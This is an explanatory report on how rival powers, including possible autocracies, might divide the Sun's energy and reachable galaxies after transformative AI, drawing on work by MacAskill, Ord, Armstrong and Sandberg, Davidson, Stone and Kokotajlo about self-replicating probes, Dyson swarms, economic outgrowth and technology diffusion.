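# How rival powers might divide cosmic resources after transformative AI

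## What there is to divide and how it could be reached

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human work, including research, and so speed up technology and industry many times over. It may make settling space cheap and fast while rival states, some of them possibly autocracies, still share the Earth. Most discussion of autocracy and advanced AI concerns a single regime taking over the world. A narrower question is whether a regional autocracy could end up with much of the universe without ever conquering the planet. A regional autocracy is a state under one ruler or a small group that controls part of the Earth while independent rivals survive.

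In this report, a power's share is the fraction of usable matter and energy that it controls. A power could have a large share without anything good coming of it.

### From AI to industry in space

Cheaper rockets make cosmic resources only a little easier to reach. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the price of putting a kilogram into space fell over four decades from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. That thirtyfold fall makes satellites affordable, but it is not enough to put factories on Mercury.

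The case for something much faster rests on labour, starting with research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more hardware, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, almost all further growth in research effort comes from AI. In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires total research effort to rise 600-fold over those ten years. Their cautious scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, gives a ten-million-fold rise. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment is scarce, but the cautious scenario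 still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

Factories have always needed people, so adding machines without adding workers has brought diminishing returns. That limit would disappear if AI could direct the work and dextrous robots could do it. Robots would mine the ore, make the parts and assemble more robots, along with the power plants and chip factories needed to keep expanding production. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. They expect a slow start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

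Growth of that kind would soon reach Earth's limits. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. Fourteen doublings would raise that to the power of all the sunlight falling on Earth, but heat would become a problem sooner. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. To keep growing, industry would have to expand into space. Going from 12 trillion watts to the Sun's entire output would take about 45 doublings, which is 45 years at one doubling a year or 135 years at one every three years. Whether large-scale space industry arrives within decades of transformative AI therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, and no economy has ever grown at the fast end of that range. As a precedent for still faster growth, MacAskill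 and Moorhouse point to living things, some of which double in days.

### The prizes in order of size

The nearest resource is Earth orbit, which holds almost no matter but is valuable for its position. More than 10,000 satellites were working in low Earth orbit by mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports, and states depend on them for communications, navigation and early warning of missile launches.

The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷, or half a billionth. A rival power could collect much of the rest with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would give its owner some 300 billion times the power humanity uses today.

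Beyond that is the Milky Way, whose stars together emit about 4 × 10³⁷ watts of light, a hundred billion times the Sun's output. Next is the reachable universe, which consists of all the galaxies that a craft leaving now could ever reach. Ord calls it the affectable universe. It has an edge because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never catch up with the more distant ones. The edge is now 16.5 billion light years away. Inside it are about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars that together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light. These are less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

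The Milky Way accounts for roughly a billionth of the power in the reachable universe, so an autocracy could seize every star in the galaxy, including the Sun, and still hold a negligible share. Rivals seeking a large share would have to compete for other galaxies.

The reachable universe is also shrinking, by about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or some three galaxies. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of it out of reach, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain within reach. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush, because a year's delay is made up for if it makes the craft faster by one part in 5 billion. A state that launches ten years after the leader loses two billionths of the reachable universe to the expansion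 of space. Any further loss from launching late would be due to the leader arriving first.

All these totals are rough, and some are probably too high, because dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter and nobody knows how to use either. Counting only starlight, on the other hand, understates the available energy. Stars radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. The totals also depend on speed, since craft limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter. The edge of the reachable region depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If that density falls quickly enough, there is no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Measurements favour a constant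 density, but Ord does not regard the question as settled.

### Probes that build more probes

No state could ship ready-made settlements to billions of galaxies, so the usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, an automated craft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. 80,000 Hours compares it to an acorn, which uses soil and sunlight to grow into an oak that drops more acorns.

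The mathematician Martin Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes how this might go in practice. A craft brakes into a star system carrying a collection of robots and what Barlow calls a slow assembler. The robots survey the moons and asteroids and bring back metals and ices. The assembler refines these into components, a little at a time, and the components become a large factory. The factory makes new robots and new assemblers, loads them into new craft and launches those at further stars. Barlow allows 1,000 years between arrival and the next launches, hops of up to 100 light years, and a speed of only 1% of light. The frontier then advances at

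frontier speed = hop length / (building time + hop length / craft speed)

which comes to 10/11 of the speed of the craft, because each hop lasts 10,000 years and the stop for building adds only a tenth to it. The probes cover the galaxy in about ten million years. Earlier estimates, which Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, collects, run from 4 million to 300 million.

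Self-replicating probes are attractive because of their low cost. As Ellery (2025) points out in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the civilisation at home pays for the first generation and gets all the later ones free. A leading state therefore needs only enough industry to build the first generation, but so does a much weaker rival.

The best-known objection concerns copying errors. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a mutated probe might turn on its makers, or go on reproducing until it had converted the whole galaxy into probes, and that no prudent civilisation would take the risk. Wiley replies that filling the galaxy takes something like 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single cancer. Engineers can also add checks that stop a faulty copy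 from working at all; Ellery proposes error-correcting codes and a fixed limit on the number of generations. Cell division shows that copying on this scale need not end in disaster, but the comparison depends on a factory on an asteroid copying itself at least as faithfully as a cell does, and there is no such factory to examine.

Opinions about timing have shifted. Barlow, writing when early hopes for AI had long gone unmet, supposed that both the AI and the engines would come within a few hundred years. Ellery now treats self-replication as a near-term capability that may arrive before the engines needed to send self-replicating machines to the stars.

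### Every galaxy from one launch site

Sending probes directly to other galaxies would be faster than spreading from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to launch probes from our own neighbourhood to every galaxy they could reach. They were interested in aliens, because if this is easy, it is odd that none have done it to us. They use what they call exploratory engineering, which means designing with technology that does not yet exist but that known physics allows. They assume that people can eventually do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task a person can do. Transformative AI would largely satisfy the second assumption.

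One proposal for building a Dyson swarm starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machinery that digs up the planet and launches the material into orbit, where it is made into mirrors that beam back energy for more digging. The proposal assumes that each batch takes five years to process and put in place, that a tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material, and that half of the planet's material is suitable. Because each batch speeds up the next, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The swarm would use less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets.

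Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, including its computer and manipulator arms. The argument that a replicator could be this small rests on a comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered device for building a large factory that makes more acorns. The assumed upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

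Electromagnetic guns fixed at the launch site would get the probes up to speed, so the probes need no fuel to depart. They do need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost:

launch mass / payload mass = exp( artanh(v/c) / u )

where v is the speed the probe has to shed, c is the speed of light, and u is the engine's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For fission u is about 0.04, for fusion 0.08, and for engines that annihilate matter with antimatter 0.57. Since u sits inside an exponential, each engine has a speed beyond which the fuel becomes absurd. A fission probe needs 31 tonnes to stop from half the speed of light and 32 million tonnes to stop from 80% of it. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each engine with a speed it can manage.

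| Braking engine | Launch speed (% of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Energy given to the probes | Launch time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules | 6 hours |
| Matter–antimatter | 99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules | 2 hours 20 minutes |
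| None | 99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 9 × 10²⁸ joules | 24 minutes |

The launch times assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that the guns lose half of that power. The craft without an engine relies on the expansion of space to slow it down, which suits only the most distant targets. Going from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by about 36, so a power with modestly better engineering could claim much more territory, even without overtaking its rivals' probes. Even the fastest probes reach far fewer galaxies than the 20 billion that Ord counts. Ord assumes more galaxies in a given volume and measures how far light can travel, while Armstrong and Sandberg's craft coast and lose speed as space expands.

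The six hours in the title is the launch time for fusion probes, the most energy-intensive case with the lighter replicator. With the 500-tonne replicator, the same launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg call that insignificant on a cosmic scale, which it is, but it would matter a good deal to rival states. A leader that could launch probes to every target in six hours might finish before anyone could respond, while one that needed the Sun's whole output for thousands of years would have to stop its rivals from building their own swarms for all of that time. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there would partly solve this problem. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, which would reduce even the worst case to between about a decade and a little over a century.

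Much of the design remains unproven, and Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that engine efficiency is one of its weakest points. They assume the fission rocket achieves 90% of the theoretical maximum. If the efficiency were half that, the equation above gives a launch mass about 300 times larger, or some 9,500 tonnes per probe.

The other difficulty is dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade, and the probes carry no shield. For one probe to arrive, exp(dAρ) must set out, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31 probes, which the paper rounds up to 40. With ten times as much dust it would be about 700 trillion, and the paper concedes that getting beyond the Local Group would then be problematic. The paper also assumes a cross-section of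 one square centimetre. A 5 kg probe that narrow would be a rod several metres long, which is conceivable. But 35 tonnes of solid uranium at the same width would be a needle 18 kilometres long, so the heavier craft would almost certainly need the shielding that the calculation omits.

Nor has anyone shown that a gun can accelerate a working machine to such speeds, or that the machine would still work after a journey of billions of years. The calculation is best read as evidence that a power with a Dyson swarm would have more than enough energy to launch the probes. Whether it could build them is an open engineering question, and a leader in AI research would presumably have an advantage in solving it.

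### How far a lead in strength carries

Suppose two powers can both build the probes, and one is stronger. How much more does it get? Economists have a standard formula for contests of this kind, usually associated with Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how rivals spend money to win a prize:

share = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Here x and y are the two sides' strengths, and m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If the strengths are 60 and 40, the stronger side gets 60% when m is 1, 69% when m is 2, and 90% when m is about 5.4. Its share approaches 100% as m grows without limit. When m is zero, strength has no effect and the sides split evenly.

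In a proportional division, each power's share matches its strength when settlement begins, which corresponds to an exponent m of 1. In a winner-takes-most contest, a modest advantage in strength yields a far larger advantage in share, which requires an m well above 1. Such a contest favours an autocracy only if the autocracy is ahead. With an m that turns 60% of the strength into 90% of the resources, a regime with 20% of the strength would get less than 0.1% of the resources.

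Much of the disagreement about who would get what can be read as disagreement about m and about who starts ahead. Those who expect a leader to take most of space think that m is high, or that the larger economy will grow faster and so enter the contest with a much bigger x, while those who expect rivals to keep their proportions think that m stays near 1. Advocates of a treaty want to settle the shares in advance, but what each side will accept depends on what it thinks it would win without a treaty. If the existing legal ban on territorial claims in space held, the winner of the race would have no legal title to what it reached.

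The formula is a simplification, and m may vary by location. It could be very high in Earth orbit, where one dominant power might be able to shoot down everyone else's rockets, and close to 1 among galaxies too far apart for anyone to dominate.

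## The case that an early leader takes most of it

An early leader could end up with most of space in two ways. Its economy could outgrow everyone else's before settlement begins, so that even a division in proportion to economic size would give it nearly everything. Or a modest lead on entering space could grow into a huge one, because being ahead is an advantage in the contest for space itself. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very rapid progress in AI, argues that the first is plausible and leaves the second open.

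Davidson asks whether growth alone could give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Such a country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other states would use force to stop it, and he says his conclusions are tentative.

### Why faster growth could widen a lead

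In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, it will still be eight times as large after a century of such growth.

Growth would accelerate if AI and robots let an economy manufacture its own labour. Suppose a country doubles its factories and its workforce, including its researchers. Output would double even if technology did not improve. But the additional researchers would also improve technology, so output would more than double, and the next doubling would come sooner. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and describes three related arguments for growth ten times faster than is typical today. All three depend on AI being able to substitute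 for labour and on the economy being able to accumulate more AI.

Davidson illustrates the effect with an equation for an economy's output at time t:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's output at the start, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. In this example, k is 1, the leader starts with 0.6 of the world's output, and its rival starts with 0.4. If the leader initially grows at 3% a year, one unit of t is 20 years.

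| t | Years from the start | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 32 | 15 | 1.11 | 93% |
| 1.65 | 33 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |

The leader's share of world output rises by nine percentage points in the first 20 years and by another 24 in the next 12. The rival's share falls from 40% to 7%, but its output nearly triples, so its people may be richer than ever.

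If a rival follows the same growth curve as the leader, a fixed number of years behind, the leader's relative advantage widens as growth speeds up. In Davidson's rough example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99% of their combined output.

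Taken literally, the equation gives the leader infinite output shortly after t = 1.66, which no economy can achieve. Davidson's example shows that the argument doesn't depend on infinite output. Growth only has to accelerate until output doubles every couple of years, and the growth rate can then level off. He thinks that at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double in weeks.

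He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. If some essential work remained difficult to automate, growth would still depend on how fast people could do that work, and it might never accelerate enough to separate the leader from the rest. The economist Jason Furman doubts the value of the lead and expects being first to matter only in some areas, according to *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026).

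### Why the leader needs half of world output

In the equation, each country lives only off its own production. But countries that trade share the benefits of each other's growth, so the relevant economies are trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else by refusing to trade, the others could keep trading with each other as a bloc three times its size. With starting outputs of 0.25 and 0.75, the American share falls below 5% by t = 1.2 under the equation.

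A country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. It would then pull ahead even without trade, so it can threaten to walk away from any deal that doesn't preserve its lead. A country with less than half can't make that threat, and Davidson doubts that it could bargain its way above half, since the obvious bargain leaves everyone's share unchanged. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

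AI might give a country more than half of world output before the race to outgrow the others begins. Davidson points to Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same rise would take China from about a fifth of world output to two thirds. Britain is a loose precedent, because it took four centuries and never came near a majority. A country that already has a quarter of the world's output also has much less room to grow relative to everyone else. But the comparison does show that a country leading an industrial revolution can greatly increase its share of world output.

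A bloc could start with a larger share than any single country. Davidson adds up the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. If any one member left, the bloc would fall below half.

No country or bloc makes everything it needs. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but a leader that had 60% of world output before would still have 60% afterwards. The leader could also separate gradually, accepting slower growth instead of a collapse. If output were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover the lost output.

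Members of a bloc have another reason to hesitate. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from then doing the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. This favours a large unitary state over an alliance of the same size.

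He mainly doubts whether the leader could stop others from copying its inventions. He thinks preventing this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, but that with such an effort the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest.

### Taking what nobody owns

Even a leader that outgrew everyone else on Earth might not stay ahead. Once it had discovered most of what there is to discover, its growth would slow, and the others would catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could avoid this by seizing resources that nobody yet controls. These include the high seas and patents, but by far the largest is the sunlight that misses the Earth. A leader that captured this sunlight could dwarf a rival confined to Earth, even if their technology were equal.

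Davidson asks, without settling the question, whether a country with 60% of world output could end up with more than 90% of the solar system. In the contest formula, that would take an exponent of about 5.4. One reason he gives to expect 60% instead is that the other countries would understand that a country with nearly all the Sun's energy could dominate them completely, and would do what they could to prevent it. But the leader might find a way to guarantee that it would leave their territory and independence alone, which would give them less reason to resist, and whoever gets to space first may have advantages there.

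If each country takes a share of space equal to its share of world output, going into space can make an existing dominance permanent but cannot create one. A country that had reached 90% of world output through a temporary lead in technology could take 90% of the solar system before its rivals caught up, after which equal technology would no longer restore the balance. A country with 60% of world output would keep 60%, and could turn that majority into near-total control only if the contest were winner-takes-most.

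### Earth first, then the Sun

In November 2025 Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, described three stages at which a single actor might gain control of humanity's long-term future. The first is on Earth, where the owner of the most powerful AI or the best self-replicating machines might win. If nobody does, the rivals compete for the Sun by building Dyson swarms. If several of them still hold power after that, they compete for the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the stage on Earth decides about 70% of the outcome, the stage at the Sun about 30%, and the third almost none.

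These percentages are impressions, but there is a clear argument for ranking the Sun above the stars. If one state put everything into sending a craft to the nearest star and another put everything into building a swarm around the Sun, the first would have to rely on rockets or on lasers built with Earth's resources. The second would start later but would soon have enough energy to launch faster craft at thousands of stars. It could also block the laser beam that the first state needs to accelerate its craft or slow it down on arrival.

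Davidson questioned in the comments whether the stage at the Sun adds much. He guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving the planet. His equation, if it holds, supports this guess, since in the table above the leader reaches 93% when world output has risen 16-fold. If power use also rose 16-fold, it would still be only about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth, far below the level at which waste heat becomes a problem.

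Stone replied that space might have its own dynamics, in which a leader might shut rivals out, or reach resources first and defend them. A leader might also gain just by starting an industrial boom in space before anyone else, because growth on Earth will eventually slow while a Dyson swarm can keep expanding. Stone conceded that the second stage might not matter very much.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would get a head start at the Sun. Machines that can build a swarm can also build factories on Earth, so every power that had them would already be racing to expand and wouldn't let a rival get a year ahead. Stone answered that powers might race for different things. A weaker state could start building a swarm while stronger ones were still building up their economies on Earth. It might overtake them if it already had mines and factories in space, or if it invested on a scale that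 others rejected as too harmful to their prosperity and security. Stone added that whoever controlled a swarm might still lose to a much more intelligent AI on Earth.

This kind of lead differs from the one in Davidson's growth argument. A power whose economy is far from the largest could still win, as long as it moves early enough and nobody stops it.

### What an early start in the solar system is worth

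Suppose two powers build solar collectors in space with the same technology, and each starts with the same amount of equipment. Both fleets grow exponentially at the same rate. If h is the head start and d is the time in which a fleet doubles, then while both are growing

leader's fleet / rival's fleet = 2^(h/d)

A head start of one doubling gives the leader two thirds of the total, three doublings give it 89%, and seven give it over 99%. Once the collectors have used up the available sunlight or raw material, each side can expand only at the other's expense, and whatever happens next starts from the division they have reached.

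The doubling time matters as much as the head start. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm proposal assumes that each batch of collectors takes five years to make, so a lead of a few months would make little difference. Stone considers five years extremely conservative and imagines that advanced robots might turn asteroid material into collectors within days or weeks, though a shortage of some rare material could slow them down. If the doubling time were one month, a seven-month lead would be enough for the leader to take 99%.

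The rival could make up for a late start by beginning with more equipment, but the investment required rises quickly with the delay. On Stone's figures, a builder that starts four years late has to invest about 80 times as much as the first one did, and one that starts five years late about 150 times. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need about $40 billion. A large state could find that money, but it is less certain that it could manufacture and launch that much equipment before the gap widened further. The rival might also notice late, since thin collectors are hard to see edge-on and the leader could present its work as ordinary asteroid mining, but Stone gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide a project this way.

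In a podcast that Forethought (2026) released in November, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a physicist who had worked there on AI and space, discussed several advantages of industrialising the solar system early, including access to scarce orbital slots. A satellite operator needs an unused position and unused radio frequencies, which now generally go to the first applicant. Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* reports that Philip Johnston of Starcloud, which is working on data centres in space, expects early movers to acquire positions they can later sell. His company stands to benefit if he is right. Slots near the Earth would matter most in the early years, and would do little to hold back a rival that could build among the asteroids.

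An early leader can also learn by iterating. A power that has already launched ten generations of mining equipment has learned from failures its rival has yet to experience. This matters in space robotics, for example, because machines that dig, weld and assemble without gravity or air are hard to test properly on the ground.

An early leader's most durable advantage may be the ability to build equipment in space instead of launching it from Earth. Orbital data centres depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket lowering launch prices towards $100 a kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*. Even at that price, launching a million tonnes of equipment would cost $100 billion. A power with working factories on the Moon or an asteroid could make its next million tonnes there without paying for any launches, while its rival would have to launch everything from Earth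 until it had factories of its own.

An AI leader's first steps into space might pay for themselves. Sunlight in orbit is stronger than on the ground and almost constant, which makes energy for computing cheaper, so the leader could have a commercial reason to move some of its data centres there. It could then use the experience and equipment for larger projects. Stone argues that early control of asteroids, fuel depots, the Moon's poles and launch sites could create inequalities that even advanced AI would not remove.

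Competition for sunlight could be harsher than competition for asteroids. A power can place its collectors closer to the Sun than its rival's and take the light first. The rival can respond by moving closer still, until the heat becomes too much for one side's materials. Stone takes this as a reason to doubt that several powers could share the Sun for long. The power with the better engineering would take most of the light, and that could be the power that started second.

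### How an autocracy might come to lead

The arguments so far don't favour autocracies in particular. Davidson thinks the most likely way to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips, in which case the countries left behind would be authoritarian. The United States also starts well ahead in space. Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service.

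China is the obvious candidate for an autocracy that leads through industrial scale. Davidson thinks it could produce more than half of world output if it took the lead in AI, especially if developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) required a huge industrial build-out. Different countries might then lead on Earth and in space. The podcast discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

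An autocracy with a smaller economy might still win if it used its output better. Davidson's equation gives every country the same k, but a state that puts more of its output into new factories and less into its citizens' consumption would have a higher one. When k differs, the economy with the larger product of k and starting output pulls ahead, so the threshold is no longer half of world output. An autocracy with 40% of world output would need a k more than 1.5 times that of a rival bloc with 60%. At 1.6 times, it would overtake the bloc before t = 1.5 and have about 85% of their combined output by t = 1.55. With 20% of world output against 80%, it would need a k more than four times as high, which is much harder to imagine. An autocrat who does not face elections would also find it easier to make the outsized investment in space that Stone describes.

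Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a reason to think that centralised states would be more efficient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Large companies have many advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales and gaining from bigger networks. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large companies grow. Much of that cost exists because people want different things. Managers have to check on employees whose interests differ from theirs, and two firms may miss a profitable deal because neither trusts what the other claims about its goods. If all the workers were copies of one AI that faithfully served the chief executive, these costs would almost disappear, and the company could keep growing. On efficiency grounds alone,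 Wei Dai sees no reason why one AI should not run the entire economy.

Wei Dai thinks it quite plausible that some governments would nationalise everything productive and put it under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and so out-compete any country unwilling to do the same. Authoritarian states would face the least political resistance to doing this.

The argument identifies a real limit on the size of organisations that AI could remove, but it assumes there are no others. An economy run by copies of one system might make the same mistake everywhere at once or fall to a single attack, and it might produce fewer new ideas than an economy of competing firms. If rival countries had equally good AI, each could centralise, and none would gain on the others. An autocracy's advantage therefore depends on democracies refusing to centralise too. Democracies could centralise partially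 by letting private companies grow much larger, without giving one ruler the whole economy.

A democracy could also become an autocracy after taking the lead. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would try to outgrow the rest of the world. To do so, the government would have to stop American companies from competing to sell their AI abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer. Many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included, for the sake of dominance. A small group that had seized power in a coup might not share these objections. It would probably want more power for its own sake, and it could block the sales if it used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Davidson therefore considers a coup one of the likelier routes to a deliberate attempt to outgrow the world.

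Much would depend on when the coup came. At today's proportions, the United States needs its allies to reach a majority of world output, and democratic allies might well abandon a country that had just become a dictatorship. If the coup came after AI had raised American output above half the world's total, the new regime would have a majority without them.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company is centrally directed, so it would find it easier than a country to refuse deals that helped its rivals. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before that monopoly ended. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine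 months. But Davidson estimates that they would double only once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, and competitors would almost certainly have caught up in AI by then. He now thinks the company's chances are somewhat better, because once AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, it might be able to design machines that double much faster. He still considers success unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene before a private firm acquired that much industrial power.

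## The case that rivals keep shares close to their starting strength

Foreign governments would also have reasons to intervene if a country started to outgrow them. They might not have to do much, because a rival that has the leader's technology can do whatever the leader does, only on a smaller scale. If a power with 60% of the resources builds solar collectors and probes, a power with 40% can build two thirds as many, and the shares stay where they started. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the contest formula. It only works if the technology reaches the rivals before they fall too far behind to catch up, and if they have some way to make the leader leave room for them.

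### How the leader's inventions would spread

Technological diffusion is the spread of a leader's inventions to others through trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. During the twentieth century it helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States, because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument that one country could outgrow the world. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek recently built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He also notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing power to answer.

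Davidson expects AI's benefits to spread widely between countries because AI supplies only one of the things an economy needs. If the United States led in AI, its systems could design new robots, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be in other countries. American AI firms could make a lot of money by putting these to use and would compete fiercely to do so. An American system might direct workers in a German factory as they built the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI firms wanted the factory's business, its owners could keep most of the profit. If there were only one AI firm, it could charge a monopoly price and take most of the profit, but the German government could still tax whatever the factory produced.

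Preventing this would require a ban on foreign sales, which would cost the AI firms much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The American government would also have to keep foreigners from obtaining even one copy of a new chip or robot to take apart, which Davidson considers unrealistic. An autocracy could impose a ban more easily than a democracy, but it would still lose access to most of the world's factories and workers.

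Factories abroad don't guarantee that other countries will control the new technology. Davidson notes that American companies might gradually buy up the world's factories or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy their products.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, told Davidson that technology would spread too slowly to matter. People spy, leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If AI allowed China to innovate 100 times faster than normal, German engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new Chinese machine was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer as AI systems replaced the human researchers who knew the secrets.

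Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too. Someone copying a machine starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be roughly true if both sides had equally good AI, but he was imagining a leader at least several months ahead. Davidson then estimated that if AI were rapidly improving its own software, a six-month lead could amount to a millionfold advantage in effective computing power, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He accepted that Germany might well fail to keep up using AI that far behind.

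But software can't keep improving at that rate forever. When it slows down, the lagging countries will soon have AI almost as good as the leader's, and Davidson thinks they could still catch up if building robots and factories takes many more years. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by then. They disagree mainly about how fast industry can grow. A six-month head start makes the leader's industry 64 times as large as that of a rival starting from the same base if industry doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as large if it doubles every year.

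Some of Kokotajlo's earlier work supports Davidson's side. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one power could dominate even if AI progressed fairly gradually. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was enough for dominance in the industrial era, so a lead of four months to three years would be enough if innovation became 10 to 100 times faster. He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly assumed a lead measured in years would survive the acceleration.

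He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. The time gap holds only if each side relies on its own discoveries. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead becomes almost as hard as stretching one to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

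The same correction applies to Davidson's example of a country that turns a 14-year lead into over 99% of combined output. If the two countries instead share their inventions and grow at the same rate, the leader's economy stays 50% larger than its rival's, as it was at the start. By the time output doubles every two years, the leader is 14 months ahead, and its share of combined output is still 60%. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive strategic advantage is possible if research is concentrated enough, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of the acceleration would probably gain one.

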